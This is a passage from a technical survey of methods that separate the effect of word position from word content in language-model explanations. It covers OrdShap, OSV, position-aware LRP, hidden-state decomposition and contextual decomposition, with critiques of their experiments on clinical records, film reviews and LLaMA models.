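where $S$ is the set of words still present, $\ell_i$ is the place of word $i$ and $\bar\ell$ is the middle place. The $\alpha_i$ are the value importances and the $\beta_i$ estimate the slopes. It is much faster because each run of the model helps to estimate every word's scores.

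However, the estimated slopes may differ from those in the table. The fit leaves out the complete sentence, and for "not good" the remaining subsets contain only one word each. The toy model's output for a single word does not depend on its position, so the fit gives correct value importances of −1 and +1 but slopes of 0 instead of +2 and −2. In longer sentences, two or more words can interact within a subset, so the fit can detect at least part of the effect of position. Still, nearly all of OrdShap's published results come from this algorithm.

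### OrdShap on health records and reviews

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. Each record lists in order the laboratory tests, drugs and infusions from a patient's stay, and small BERT-type models predicted whether the patient would die and whether the stay would last at least three days. For MIMIC-III, the models received the first 12 hours of the stay, up to 150 tokens. Hill and colleagues also tested OrdShap on IMDb film reviews, using DistilBERT, a small BERT-type classifier. For the reviews, they used whole sentences as the units, so the words inside each sentence kept their order.

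To test the slopes, they moved tokens with positive slopes towards the end and tokens with negative slopes towards the beginning. If the slopes are right, the model should become more confident in its original prediction. They did the same with scores from five other methods and with random scores. The table gives the average confidence as more tokens move, measured as the area under the curve.

| Task | OrdShap slopes | Best other method | Random scores |
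|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

OrdShap did best in every comparison, but the other methods were not designed to indicate where a token should go, so random scores are a more informative baseline. OrdShap's advantage over random scores is large on eICU, modest on MIMIC-III and small on IMDb. The small advantage on IMDb may be because the model hardly uses the order of sentences. The result does not show whether the model uses the order of words within sentences.

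Hill and colleagues tested whether the value importances identify tokens that matter wherever they stand. They kept only the top-scoring tokens, or removed them, then shuffled the input and checked whether the model's decision stayed the same. OrdShap did best in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was removing the top sentences on IMDb, where an ordinary Shapley approximation did better. Most of OrdShap's leads were small. For length of stay in eICU, keeping the top tokens gave 0.913 for OrdShap and 0.906 for the runner-up, with standard errors of about 0.01. The test also favours OrdShap because its value importances are themselves averages over shuffled inputs.

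One patient's record shows how the separation can help a user. The model predicted a stay of under three days. Ordinary Shapley values gave a bedside glucose test a high score, while OrdShap attributed the test's importance mainly to its timing, with a later test pointing to a longer stay. Hill and colleagues find this intuitive because the test is routine and by itself indicates little about a patient's condition. That makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful to the model. They also tested OrdShap on synthetic data, where the correct answer is known.

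OSV gave a feature's value and its position separate scores three years before OrdShap. Hill and colleagues do not cite OSV, and write that, to the best of their knowledge, OrdShap is the first method to separate the two effects. The two methods separate them differently. OSV's scores add up to the actual prediction, but its word scores include part of the effect of order. OrdShap's value importances exclude order completely, and its slopes indicate in which direction a word would have to move, but its scores do not add up to the prediction.

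### The objection from unnatural shuffles

Both methods run the model on scrambled inputs, so they have the same problem as Feldman and colleagues' scrambled sentences. If a classifier's confidence drops whenever a text is ill-formed, both methods will credit the positions even if the classifier never uses order to interpret a sentence.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the model or its input. Validity requires that the model's training covered such interventions, because otherwise the measured effect may only reflect how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

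By this definition, OSV and OrdShap are not valid for almost any ordinary language model. Neither are occlusion and ordinary Shapley values if the model wasn't trained on text with blanked-out words. Madsen and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on the kind of altered input that the explanation method uses. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in masked tokens, so a masked word is a familiar input. Doing the same for word order would mean training on shuffled text, but this could change how much the model relies on order. The scores would then explain a different model from the one people wanted to understand.

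The toy model has no training data, which makes it convenient for checking agreement by itself. Releasing both positions of "not good" raises the average output from −2 to 0. The two OSV position scores of −1/6 predict a rise of only 1/3, because OSV assigns the rest of the credit to the words. OrdShap does better. Its slopes predict a rise of 2 from moving "good" one place earlier and another 2 from moving "not" one place later, and swapping the words does raise the output by 4, from −2 to +2. This exact match is specific to two-word sentences, because in longer ones each entry of the table is an average over shuffles of all the other words and need not predict the effect of one particular move.

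Lu and Datta use unnatural inputs deliberately, which is reasonable when looking for weaknesses, but their follow-up tests better answer the objection to such inputs. Repeating a sentence word for word, or putting a full stop in front of it, leaves the sentence intact, and the models failed roughly where we would expect from the scores. Scores from shuffled text are most useful for making predictions to check on readable text.

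The objection is weaker when the units can naturally occur in other orders, like the sentences of a review. In their study of long lists, Chen and colleagues shuffled whole items, so every input was still an ordinary list. They did this 50 times within each arrangement of the labels and averaged the gradient-times-input scores by position. Health records fall in between, since a routine test could have happened at another hour but a follow-up test could not have come before the first.

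Two other Shapley methods for sequences do not use reordering. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) blanks out whole events in a history. *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models* (Dickinson and Meyer, 2022) averages the ordinary scores of each amino acid at each position over many protein fragments. Neither method isolates the effect of order in a single input.

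### Words and places are not independent

OSV assumes that a word's possible positions do not depend on which word it is. This is false in English, where "the" comes before its noun and almost never ends a sentence. The average therefore includes many arrangements that no writer would produce, and they count as much as the sensible ones. OrdShap, in its basic form, also allows every token in any position.

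Hill and colleagues describe a partial solution for records that consist of separate visits. Tokens from the same visit share a position, and the distance between visits can reflect the time between them. A user could similarly restrict the shuffles of a sentence to grammatical word orders. The scores would then depend on which grammar the user chose, but they would be easier to interpret.

A word's place also depends on where the other words are, because two words cannot share a place. Moving "good" to the front of "not good" moves "not" to the back, so the slopes of −2 and +2 both describe the same swap. They cannot show whether the model responds to the order of the pair or to each word's distance from the start.

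For example, a third model could add fixed scores of +2 for "good" in first place, −2 for "not" in first place, and 0 for either word in second place. It would output −2 for "not good" and +2 for "good not", as the toy model does, and its OrdShap table would be identical to the toy model's. But "not" would have no effect on "good" in this model. Absolute OSV would give the two models different scores, with −1/3 for each position instead of −1/6, but a user with only one of these numbers could not tell which kind of model produced it.

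### Slopes and running costs

A straight line can summarise a row of the OrdShap table only if the score rises or falls fairly steadily. If a word scores 0 at the beginning of a three-word sentence, 3 in the middle and 0 at the end, its slope is 0, the same as for a word whose position does not matter. Such patterns are realistic, since much of the middle got lower scores in Chen and colleagues' long lists. A token whose influence dipped there and recovered towards the end could also have a slope near zero.

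The full table would show the pattern, but only the slow sampling algorithm produces it. On the MIMIC-III length-of-stay task, an ordinary Shapley approximation took 0.7 seconds per patient, the least-squares version of OrdShap took 27 seconds, and the sampling version took 23 minutes. Across the five tasks, sampling took between 12 and 178 times as long as least squares.

OSV takes more computation than ordinary Shapley values because it doubles the number of players. For a sentence of 20 words, this raises the number of subsets from about a million to about a trillion, and most of them need several shuffles. For sequences of eight symbols, Lu and Datta ran the model about 2,400 times per example, compared with 330 for ordinary Shapley values. On HANS, they reduced the computation by producing one explanation for all the sentences that share a pattern, which took about five minutes per pattern.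 This is practical for testing a model on a fixed set of constructions, but it does not explain each sentence separately.

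## Separating position from content inside the network

OSV and OrdShap both depend on scrambled sentences. Other methods keep the sentence intact and look for the effect of position in the network's internal values. Position-aware LRP does this for a single prediction by giving positional encodings a share of the credit. An older method, developed on small translation networks, splits each hidden state into a part set by the time step, a part set by the input word, and a remainder.

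### A share for the position vector

LRP is designed to keep the total relevance the same at every layer, a property called conservation. If a transformer adds a position vector $P$ to each embedding $E$, its first layer receives only the sum, $z = E + P$. Bakish and colleagues noticed that earlier versions of LRP for transformers report the relevance of $E$ and ignore that of $P$.

Suppose that one coordinate of $P$ is 1 and the same coordinate of $E$ is 3. They add up to 4, and LRP has assigned this 4 a relevance of 8. Its usual rule for sums divides relevance in proportion to the terms:

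$$R(P) = \frac{P}{P+E}\,R(z), \qquad R(E) = \frac{E}{P+E}\,R(z)$$

The position gets a relevance of 2 and the word gets 6. A method that reports only the word's share loses a quarter of the relevance, so its scores no longer add up to the output. Bakish and colleagues measured the position's share in three sizes of DeiT, an image classification transformer that treats image patches as tokens. It was 17% in the smallest model, 22% in the middle one and 9% in the largest.

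The rule works directly for learned position vectors. For the original transformer's sine and cosine position vectors, the method treats the values as entries in a fixed table and applies the same rule, so it doesn't have to pass relevance through the sine and cosine functions.

A method could also preserve the total by assigning all 8 to the token as the score for $z$. Conservation therefore requires only that the position's share be included in some score. Whether to report it separately depends on what the user wants to know.

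The shares depend on the rule. If $P$ is −1 and $E$ is 3, the sum is 2, and the rule above splits a relevance of 8 into −4 for the position and 12 for the word. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead split relevance in proportion to absolute value, which gives 2 and 6. Both rules conserve the total, but the position counts against the prediction under the first rule and for it under the second.

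The share assigned to position can also differ from the effect of word order. For example, the model $f = \sum_t (E_t + P_t)$, with position values of 1 and 2 and word values of 3 and 4, outputs 10 whichever word comes first. LRP gives the positions a total of 3 in both cases because their values add 3 to the output. An order attribution would have to be zero, since the model ignores order.

### Rotary encodings and separate stores

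Rotary encoding adds no vector to the input, but multiplies queries and keys by a rotation matrix in every attention layer. Earlier rules treat the matrix as a constant and pass all the relevance on to the query and key. Bakish and colleagues treat it as a second factor in a product, and use the rule for products from AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for transformers, which gives each factor half. For token $i$ in a given layer, the position's relevance is

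$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde K_i)$$

where $\tilde Q_i$ and $\tilde K_i$ are the rotated query and key. If these have relevances of 6 and 2, the position gets 4.

Because rotation happens in every layer, each token has a separate store of positional relevance for each layer. The last step adds up the positive relevance entries from all these stores and for the word's embedding. Keeping only positive entries is meant to stop negative relevance in one layer from cancelling useful relevance in another.

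Passing all the relevance to the query and key already keeps the total the same, so conservation is not a reason to change the rules for rotary encoding. The only violation of conservation that Bakish and colleagues prove is for position vectors added at the input. Their proof for rotary encoding starts by assuming that the earlier rules conserve relevance.

The equal split also does not depend on what the rotation does. A rotation by zero degrees leaves the query unchanged but still receives half the relevance. A token's positional score in a layer is, by the formula, half of the relevance that reached its query and key, whether that relevance came from the token's position or its meaning.

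The method also has a rule for ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each attention score by an amount proportional to the distance between two tokens. The rule gives the adjustment a share of the attention score's relevance, then divides this share between the position numbers $i$ and $j$ according to their contributions, $i$ and $-j$, to the difference $i - j$. For tokens 10 and 8, a relevance of 1 is divided into 5 and −4. For tokens 110 and 108, the same distance apart, it is divided into 55 and −54. (The formula in the preprint omits the minus sign, so its two shares would not add up to 1.) ALiBi itself uses only the distance, so the shares that are larger in magnitude at later positions reflect a position bias of the explanation method.

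### A proof about position-dependent tasks

Bakish and colleagues also prove that earlier rules can fail when a task depends on position. Their example is a model with ALiBi and two input tokens. All the weights that produce queries, keys and values are zero, and each value is a constant $b$. The attention scores come only from ALiBi and are 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, so the output is $1 \cdot b + 0 \cdot b = b$. Earlier rules give both tokens zero relevance because they assign all of it to constants or to queries and keys that are zero.

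They call this explanation unfaithful because it loses the relevance of the positional term. But the model outputs $b$ for any two words in either order, so it does not depend on word order. Each word should therefore score zero, by the axiom that a feature with no effect must get no credit. The proof shows that positional relevance can vanish, but not that the explanation fails to account for word order.

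If we change the example so that each token's value is the word's own number, the output is the number of whichever word comes first. Ordinary LRP then gives credit to the first word and none to the second, so its scores change when the words swap places. The scores still don't show that the first word got the credit because of its position, but a separate positional score could.

### Results on LLaMA models

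The main experiments used LLaMA language models, which have rotary encoding. Three of them, including a compressed ("quantized") version of LLaMA-2, were trained further to classify IMDb film reviews. A fourth, LLaMA-3 8B, answered multiple-choice questions and predicted the next token without further training.

The researchers ranked the tokens by relevance and ran two tests. The generation test starts with an empty input and adds the most relevant tokens first. The pruning test starts with the full input and removes the least relevant first. If the ranking is good, the output should stay close to the original. The table gives the squared error summed over the whole test, so lower is better.

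| Model and task | Test | AttnLRP | Position only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, reviews | generation | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| | pruning | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| LLaMA-2 7B quantized, reviews | generation | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| | pruning | 10.067 | 10.774 | 9.685 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, reviews | generation | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| | pruning | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
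| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | generation | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| | pruning | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next token | generation | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |
| | pruning | 42.003 | 40.800 | 40.735 |

The full method had a lower error than AttnLRP in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was pruning on Tiny-LLaMA, although the paper claims better scores on every measure. The full method also scored better in all ten comparisons on a second measure, which is higher when a ranking keeps the model's output for the chosen answer high, but mostly by small margins. In the generation test on LLaMA-2 7B, for example, it scored 0.796 and AttnLRP scored 0.779.

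The paper's most striking result, a 51% reduction in error on Tiny-LLaMA (from 8.065 to 3.918), came from the position-only variant. The full method reduced the error by about 39%, to 4.915. It reduced the error by 14.5% on LLaMA-2 7B and by 3% on next-token prediction. Bakish and colleagues think the last gain was small because the texts were long, which makes shifts in relevance matter less to the prediction.

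With LLaMA-2 7B, removing the separate stores raised the error from 6.521 to 7.124 in the generation test and from 6.325 to 7.158 in the pruning test.

The position-only variant beat AttnLRP on error in eight of the ten comparisons, and Bakish and colleagues conclude that positional relevance carries much of the signal. However, in models with rotary encoding, the variant's scores come from the relevance of queries and keys, which depend on the words as well as their positions. A high score for "superb" could mean that the word's meaning attracted attention, so the result does not show that these models rely heavily on order.

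Results on images were mixed. When the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, the new method kept DeiT's accuracy higher at all three model sizes. When they removed the most relevant first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. The position-only maps tended to cover a whole animal, while AttnLRP highlighted scattered patches.

### One number per token again

Position-aware LRP computes separate relevance scores for word and position but adds them together in its final output. A token's score is 8 whether its word has a relevance of 6 and its position 2, or the reverse. The final scores don't distinguish these cases, so users get no order attribution from the full method unless they also look at the positional stores.

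Dropping negative entries also breaks conservation at the last step. In the example with −4 for the position and 12 for the word, the token's final score is 12, although the relevance to be explained was 8. Negative entries may also be evidence against the prediction, and the final score leaves that evidence out.

The experiments also do not test whether the positional scores reflect the effect of order. Masking or removing tokens can show that a ranking picks out important tokens, but gives little evidence of why they are important. Film reviews are a particularly weak test because Pham and colleagues found that BERT-type classifiers could often label them correctly after shuffling. A more direct experiment would move the tokens with high positional relevance and check whether the output changes more than when other tokens are moved, much as Hill and colleagues did with OrdShap's slopes.

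### Disputes about the underlying rules

Later research mostly concerns the rules that position-aware LRP borrows. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, showed that splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product can give different explanations of the same function. For example, $f = x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 at the point (2, 3, 4). If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. They also compared two digit-recognition networks that had the same weights and computed the same function, but grouped their matrix products differently. The networks' AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79.

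The same problem affects position's share in rotary attention. Suppose an attention score has a relevance of 8. Position-aware LRP gives 4 to the rotated query and 4 to the rotated key, and half of each goes to a rotation, so position gets 4 in total. But the score depends only on the difference between the two rotations, so a program could equally well rotate just the key by that difference. The query would then get 4, the key 2 and the rotation 2, so position would get half as much credit for the same calculation.

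You and colleagues also question whether relevance should flow through the attention weights. The earlier CP-LRP rules treat the weights as fixed and send all relevance through the values. On short film reviews, CP-LRP's scores for a BERT classifier correlated at 0.52 with the effect of masking each word, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDb reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Masking words is an imperfect standard, and AttnLRP did slightly better on another measure for the short reviews. But the choice matters for rotary encoding, which acts only on queries and keys and so would get no relevance under CP-LRP.

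Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, prefer the value route for image transformers because it conserves relevance better. It kept 0.82 of the total relevance, while AttnLRP's treatment of attention kept 0.29. AttnLRP's loss was far larger than the 9–22% that Bakish and colleagues attributed to position vectors in DeiT. Nishankar and colleagues treat rotary encoding as an ordinary linear step and assign no relevance to position. They found that AttnLRP's rule located objects better in one model, so the rule that conserves more relevance is not always more useful.

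Changing the encoding directly avoids these rules. *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026) doubled the base frequency of the rotary encoding in a 32-layer language model, one layer at a time, and measured the change in loss. The first ten layers had the largest effects, though the study estimated some layers by interpolation. If the separate stores in position-aware LRP are accurate, they should show a similar pattern for that model.

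### Splitting hidden states by averaging

*Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2021) studies how a translation network selects which source word to use next. The network's encoder turns each source word into a hidden state, and its decoder produces the translation one word at a time. At each output step, attention takes the dot product of the decoder's state with every encoder state and turns the results into weights.

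They split each hidden state into three parts, using a large set of test sentences:

1. Average all the hidden states at time step $t$, whatever the words. This is the temporal part, $\mu_t$.
2. Subtract the temporal part from each state, then average what is left over every occurrence of the same word. This is the input part, $\chi_x$, for word $x$.
3. Subtract both parts from the original state. The result is the remainder, $\Delta h_t$.

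$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t$$

For example, let each state be a single number, and let "good" and "bad" occur equally often at two time steps. The state for "good" is 5 at the first step and 7 at the second, and the state for "bad" is 1 and then 3. The temporal parts are 3 and 5, the input parts are +2 for "good" and −2 for "bad", and the remainders are all zero. If the states at the second step were 9 and 1 instead, the temporal parts would stay the same, but the input parts would be +3 and −3. "Good" would have a remainder of −1 at the first step and +1 at the second, because its effect would now depend on the time step.

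An attention score is the dot product of two states, each the sum of three parts, so it expands into nine terms. One of them, $\mu^D_s \cdot \mu^E_t$, depends only on the output step $s$ and the input step $t$. The network attends by position when this term dominates, but its attention depends on the words when terms with $\chi$ or $\Delta h$ dominate.

### Attention by position and by word

The simplest task was to replace each letter with its number, so that B A C becomes 2 1 3. Aitken and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention and an attention-only network with positional encodings. In both, the temporal parts of the encoder and decoder traced out matching curves and were most similar when $s = t$. The positional term alone was enough to reproduce the attention weights, which lay along the diagonal. The input part of each letter pointed towards the output for the correct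 number, so the letter determined which number the network produced.

When the task was to reverse the numbers, one of the two curves flipped, so that the decoder's first step matched the encoder's last. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, however, the next letter could be anywhere in the input, and the positional term was negligible. The largest contribution came from the remainder of the decoder's state and the input part of the encoder's state.

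The method revealed little about a third kind of network, a recurrent one without attention. This network's hidden states had to store everything it had read so far, so they had large remainders.

A harder synthetic task used commands such as "run twice", which becomes RUN RUN, and "run left", which becomes LTURN RUN. Both networks with attention got at least 98% of the words right. The positional term made up more than 77% of the largest attention scores. Adding the two terms that combine the decoder's temporal part with the encoder's input part and with the encoder's remainder raised this share to more than 87%.

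The networks handled "twice" differently. The recurrent encoder's state after "twice" depended on the verb before it, so the encoder treated "run twice" almost as if it were "run run". The attention-only network had no recurrence to carry the verb forward. Its state for "twice" had a negative dot product with the decoder's temporal part, which reduced attention to "twice" below what position alone would have produced. The word before had the next highest positional score, so the network attended to the verb again.

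"And" also reduced attention to itself, since it had no corresponding output. Each "and" makes the positions of later input words lag further behind those of their outputs, so both networks shifted their positional preference towards later input words. The size of this shift closely followed the average offset in the training data.

Finally, the researchers trained both networks to translate English into French, on more than 30 million sentence pairs. The positional pattern was clear at the beginning of a sentence and faded towards the end, as differences in length and word order accumulated. None of the nine terms dominated overall. The input parts still acted as a dictionary, matching "the" with "le", "la" and "les".

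Position explained much less of the hidden states in translation than in the command task. Subtracting the temporal part reduced the variation among a word's states on the command task by 90% in the recurrent network and 95% in the attention-only one. In translation, the reductions were only 8% and 25%. Most of the remaining variation there must come from something else, such as the surrounding words. The clean separation on synthetic tasks was therefore partly due to the tasks themselves.

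### When averages mislead

The temporal part is an average over real sentences, so it also reflects which words usually occur at each step. Suppose a network's state is +2 after "good" and −2 after "bad", whatever the position. If "good" always comes first and "bad" always second in the test sentences, the temporal parts are +2 and −2 and both input parts are zero. The method then attributes the state entirely to position, although the network uses only the words. This problem occurs with natural sentences but not with random letters.

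The analysis is also descriptive. It shows which terms make up an attention score, but Aitken and colleagues did not remove the temporal part and check whether the translation got worse. An attention weight is only an intermediate quantity, so even when position produced it, we cannot tell from the weight how much position contributed to the translated word.

They studied simple networks and suggested that transformers might work similarly. Their attention-only network had one attention head and no self-attention. Rotary encoding adds a further complication because it combines position with the content of queries and keys by multiplication instead of addition.

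*LLM Biases* (2026) notes that rotary attention scores mix distance with content, which makes a purely positional factor hard to isolate. Suppose the rotation is 90 degrees per step and two words have opposite keys. At distances of 0, 1 and 2, the first word might get scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the second −1, 0 and 1. Distance greatly changes both words' scores, but their average at every distance is zero, so averaging over the words would find no positional part. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that position and content are fairly simple to separate for ALiBi, but its preliminary look at rotary models could not rule out such mixing.

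Position and content may not be equally mixed throughout a model. *LeRoPE* (2026) let language models learn their rotation frequencies and found that one band of frequencies made a large, strongly positional contribution to attention scores. It may therefore be possible to partly separate position from content in some models.

### Looking inside compared with reordering

Both methods work on ordinary sentences, and they can also locate an effect within the network, which reordering alone cannot do. Position-aware LRP assigns relevance to particular tokens and layers, using about as much compute as one backward pass. The split into temporal and input parts can show whether the decoder attends to a source word because of its position or because of which word it is.

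This could help with models that repair word order before using it, since a score based on reordering shows no effect for them. The hidden states before the repair might still show that the model processes order. Positional relevance would be weaker evidence, because the model that added up its inputs also had some, even though it ignored order.

Position-aware LRP works only on models with positional encodings, because it assigns relevance to those encodings. Lu and Datta's comparison of OSV with gradients on position vectors had the same limitation. Kimi K3 has no positional encodings, so its positional relevance would be zero by construction, even if its recurrent layers and causal mask made its output depend heavily on order. Aitken and colleagues' averages require only hidden states, so they could be computed for Kimi K3, though its remainders might be as large as those of the recurrent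 network without attention.

Neither method shows what the model would output if the words were in a different order, which is where the toy model and its twin differ. A large share of relevance for position, or a strong positional term in attention, suggests where to look for an effect of order. Confirming the effect still requires changing the order or the positional signal.

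## Tests in sentiment analysis and text classification

Sentiment classifiers are convenient for testing explanations because the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, includes human sentiment labels for the phrases within each sentence as well as for the whole sentence. Researchers can therefore compare a method's score for "isn't very interesting" with a human judgement of the same words.

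Sentiment is a weak test of word order, though, because an explanation method could ignore order completely and still look good on most reviews. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained an LSTM that correctly classified 87.2% of the treebank's sentences as favourable or unfavourable. A logistic regression that used only which words were present reached 83.2%. Lu and Datta cite Pham and colleagues' finding that the single highest-scoring word is enough to predict the label correctly in over 60% of cases.

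Word order matters mainly in a few constructions. "Not" reverses the meaning of what follows, and "very" strengthens it, so "a very dull film with a good cast" is harsher than "a dull film with a very good cast". In a contrast, the clause after "but" usually gives the overall judgment. Most of the informative experiments test these constructions, especially negation. Those from before 2023 used LSTMs, other small networks and BERT-type models.

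### Negation in an LSTM

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule that assigns no relevance to gates, in order to apply LRP to an LSTM. The classifier processed each treebank sentence in both directions and assigned it to one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3% of the test sentences correctly, or 82.9% when it only distinguished positive from negative.

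A negator's score changed with the words after it. In explanations of the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" counted against the class before words like "waste" and "horrible", but in favour of it before "worth", "funny" and "good". A fixed list of word scores could not produce this, so it is good evidence of input sensitivity. It is weaker evidence of sensitivity to word order, because the negators in these examples all came before the words they negated.

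Two years later, Arras and colleagues averaged the LRP scores over many short phrases of the same type. They chose the phrases based on the classifier's predictions, to keep its errors out of the averages. In the table, "good", "bad", "not" and "very" each stand for a group of similar words, and a positive score means that the word supports the class being explained.

| Phrase | Class explained | Average scores, in order |
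|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | +2.5, −1.4 |
| "very good" | very positive | +1.1, +4.5 |
| "very bad" | very negative | +0.8, +4.3 |
| "not very good" | negative | +2.7, −0.3, −2.0 |

The pattern for "not good" does not require any interaction between the words. A model that ignored order and simply added −2.5 for "not" and +1.4 for "good" would get the same explanation. The changes of sign before "horrible" and "good" are better evidence that the LSTM combined the words.

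LRP also helped locate some of the classifier's errors. The classifier got "it never fails to engage us" wrong, and LRP gave "fails" a strong negative score. But the classifier got "never engages us" right, so it could use "never" in a simpler sentence. It also accounted for "neither" in "neither a must-see film" but rated "never a must-see film" very positive. An explanation that highlights "must-see" but not "never" is probably accurate for this classifier, even though it looks wrong to a reader.

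In the 2017 study, most of the relevance in sentences of at least 19 words fell in the second half, except when the explained class was neutral. Arras and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. Position bias in the method could produce the same pattern, and the study had no control like the random sequences that Kamp and colleagues later used.

### Scores for whole phrases

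A score for each word cannot show how much of an effect comes from combining the words. Murdoch and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition (CD), which scores any chosen phrase in an LSTM's input. It splits each hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ includes everything that involves other words. Because the LSTM's gates and signals are both sums of contributions, multiplying a gate by a signal gives several terms. CD adds a term to $\beta_t$ if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, and to $\gamma_t$ if it involves any outside word. Activation functions such as tanh don't expand into terms, so CD first divides their output among the inputs by averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be added, as Shapley values do. Multiplying the final $\beta$ by the output weights gives the phrase's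 score.

In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. These older methods measure what "favorite" contributes in this sentence, while CD is meant to measure what it contributes by itself. Context can also make a positive word's score neutral in the toy sentiment model, where the Shapley value of "good" in "not good" is 0 because the word has opposite effects with and without "not". Murdoch and colleagues nevertheless count the scores for "favorite" as a failure of the older methods.

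Murdoch and colleagues also looked for treebank reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive passages from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. CD reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages. Because people labeled which passages were positive, this mostly tests plausibility.

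For negation, they subtracted the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

$$I(\text{not good}) = \text{CD}(\text{not good}) - \text{CD}(\text{not}) - \text{CD}(\text{good})$$

This interaction score clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", whereas occlusion's interaction scores for the two kinds of phrases overlapped around zero. This separation is reasonable evidence that the LSTM had learned something about negation beyond the separate sentiments of the words.

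It does not show that the LSTM had learned the order. In the toy model, if each phrase's score is the model's output on that phrase, the interaction is −2 − 0 − 2 = −4 for "not good" and 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 for "good not". The order-blind twin gives −4 for both. So the toy model's interaction score changes with word order, but the two models get the same explanation of "not good".

*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) scores phrases differently. It takes the change in a recurrent network's state over the phrase and reduces it by the share that later steps forget. In the paper's example, "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", "dislike" is negative but "not dislike" should count as positive.

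The method's phrase scores always equal the sum of its word scores, so it has no separate term for the interaction between words. The effect of "not" on "dislike" goes to "dislike", because the network reads "dislike" second. If the toy model kept a running total in its state, the method would score "not good" as 0 for "not" and −2 for "good", the reverse of the Shapley values. The method responds to word order, but by design it gives the whole combined effect to the later word.

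### Scores that stay the same in every context

Hierarchical explanations score every phrase in a sentence's structure, from single words up to the whole sentence. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, argue that such scores should have two properties. One is non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores. The other is context independence, which means that a phrase $p$ gets the same score in any two sentences $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain it:

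$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$$

The argument for context independence is that we can measure what a combination adds only if we know what each part contributes alone. CD does not satisfy this requirement. When a signal passes through a nonlinear function, CD averages the phrase's effect with and without the actual surrounding words, so those words influence the phrase's score. ACD, a 2019 extension of CD to other networks, has a similar problem with the bias terms.

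Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over many contexts. In their simpler method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), a language model proposes replacements for the words around the phrase. SOC then measures how much the output drops when padding replaces the phrase, and averages the drop over these contexts:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S}\big[s(c, p) - s(c, \text{padding})\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of sampled contexts and $s$ is the classifier's score. The experiments used 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words. A second method, SCD, applies the same averaging inside CD.

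Context independence conflicts with order response at the level of single words. Suppose "not" comes right before "good" in a tenth of the sampled contexts. In the toy model, "good" then scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6 in both "not good" and "good not". Word order can affect only the scores of longer phrases, since "not good" and "good not" are different phrases. Jin and colleagues accept that their scores describe the model's average behaviour more than its behaviour on one sentence.

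They compared the scores with the treebank's human labels for phrases, which the classifiers had not used in training. The table gives the correlations.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Phrase alone as input | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| CD | 0.31 | 0.47 |

CD did well on LSTMs but badly on BERT, where SOC did best. On the LSTM, giving the model the phrase by itself worked about as well as the new methods.

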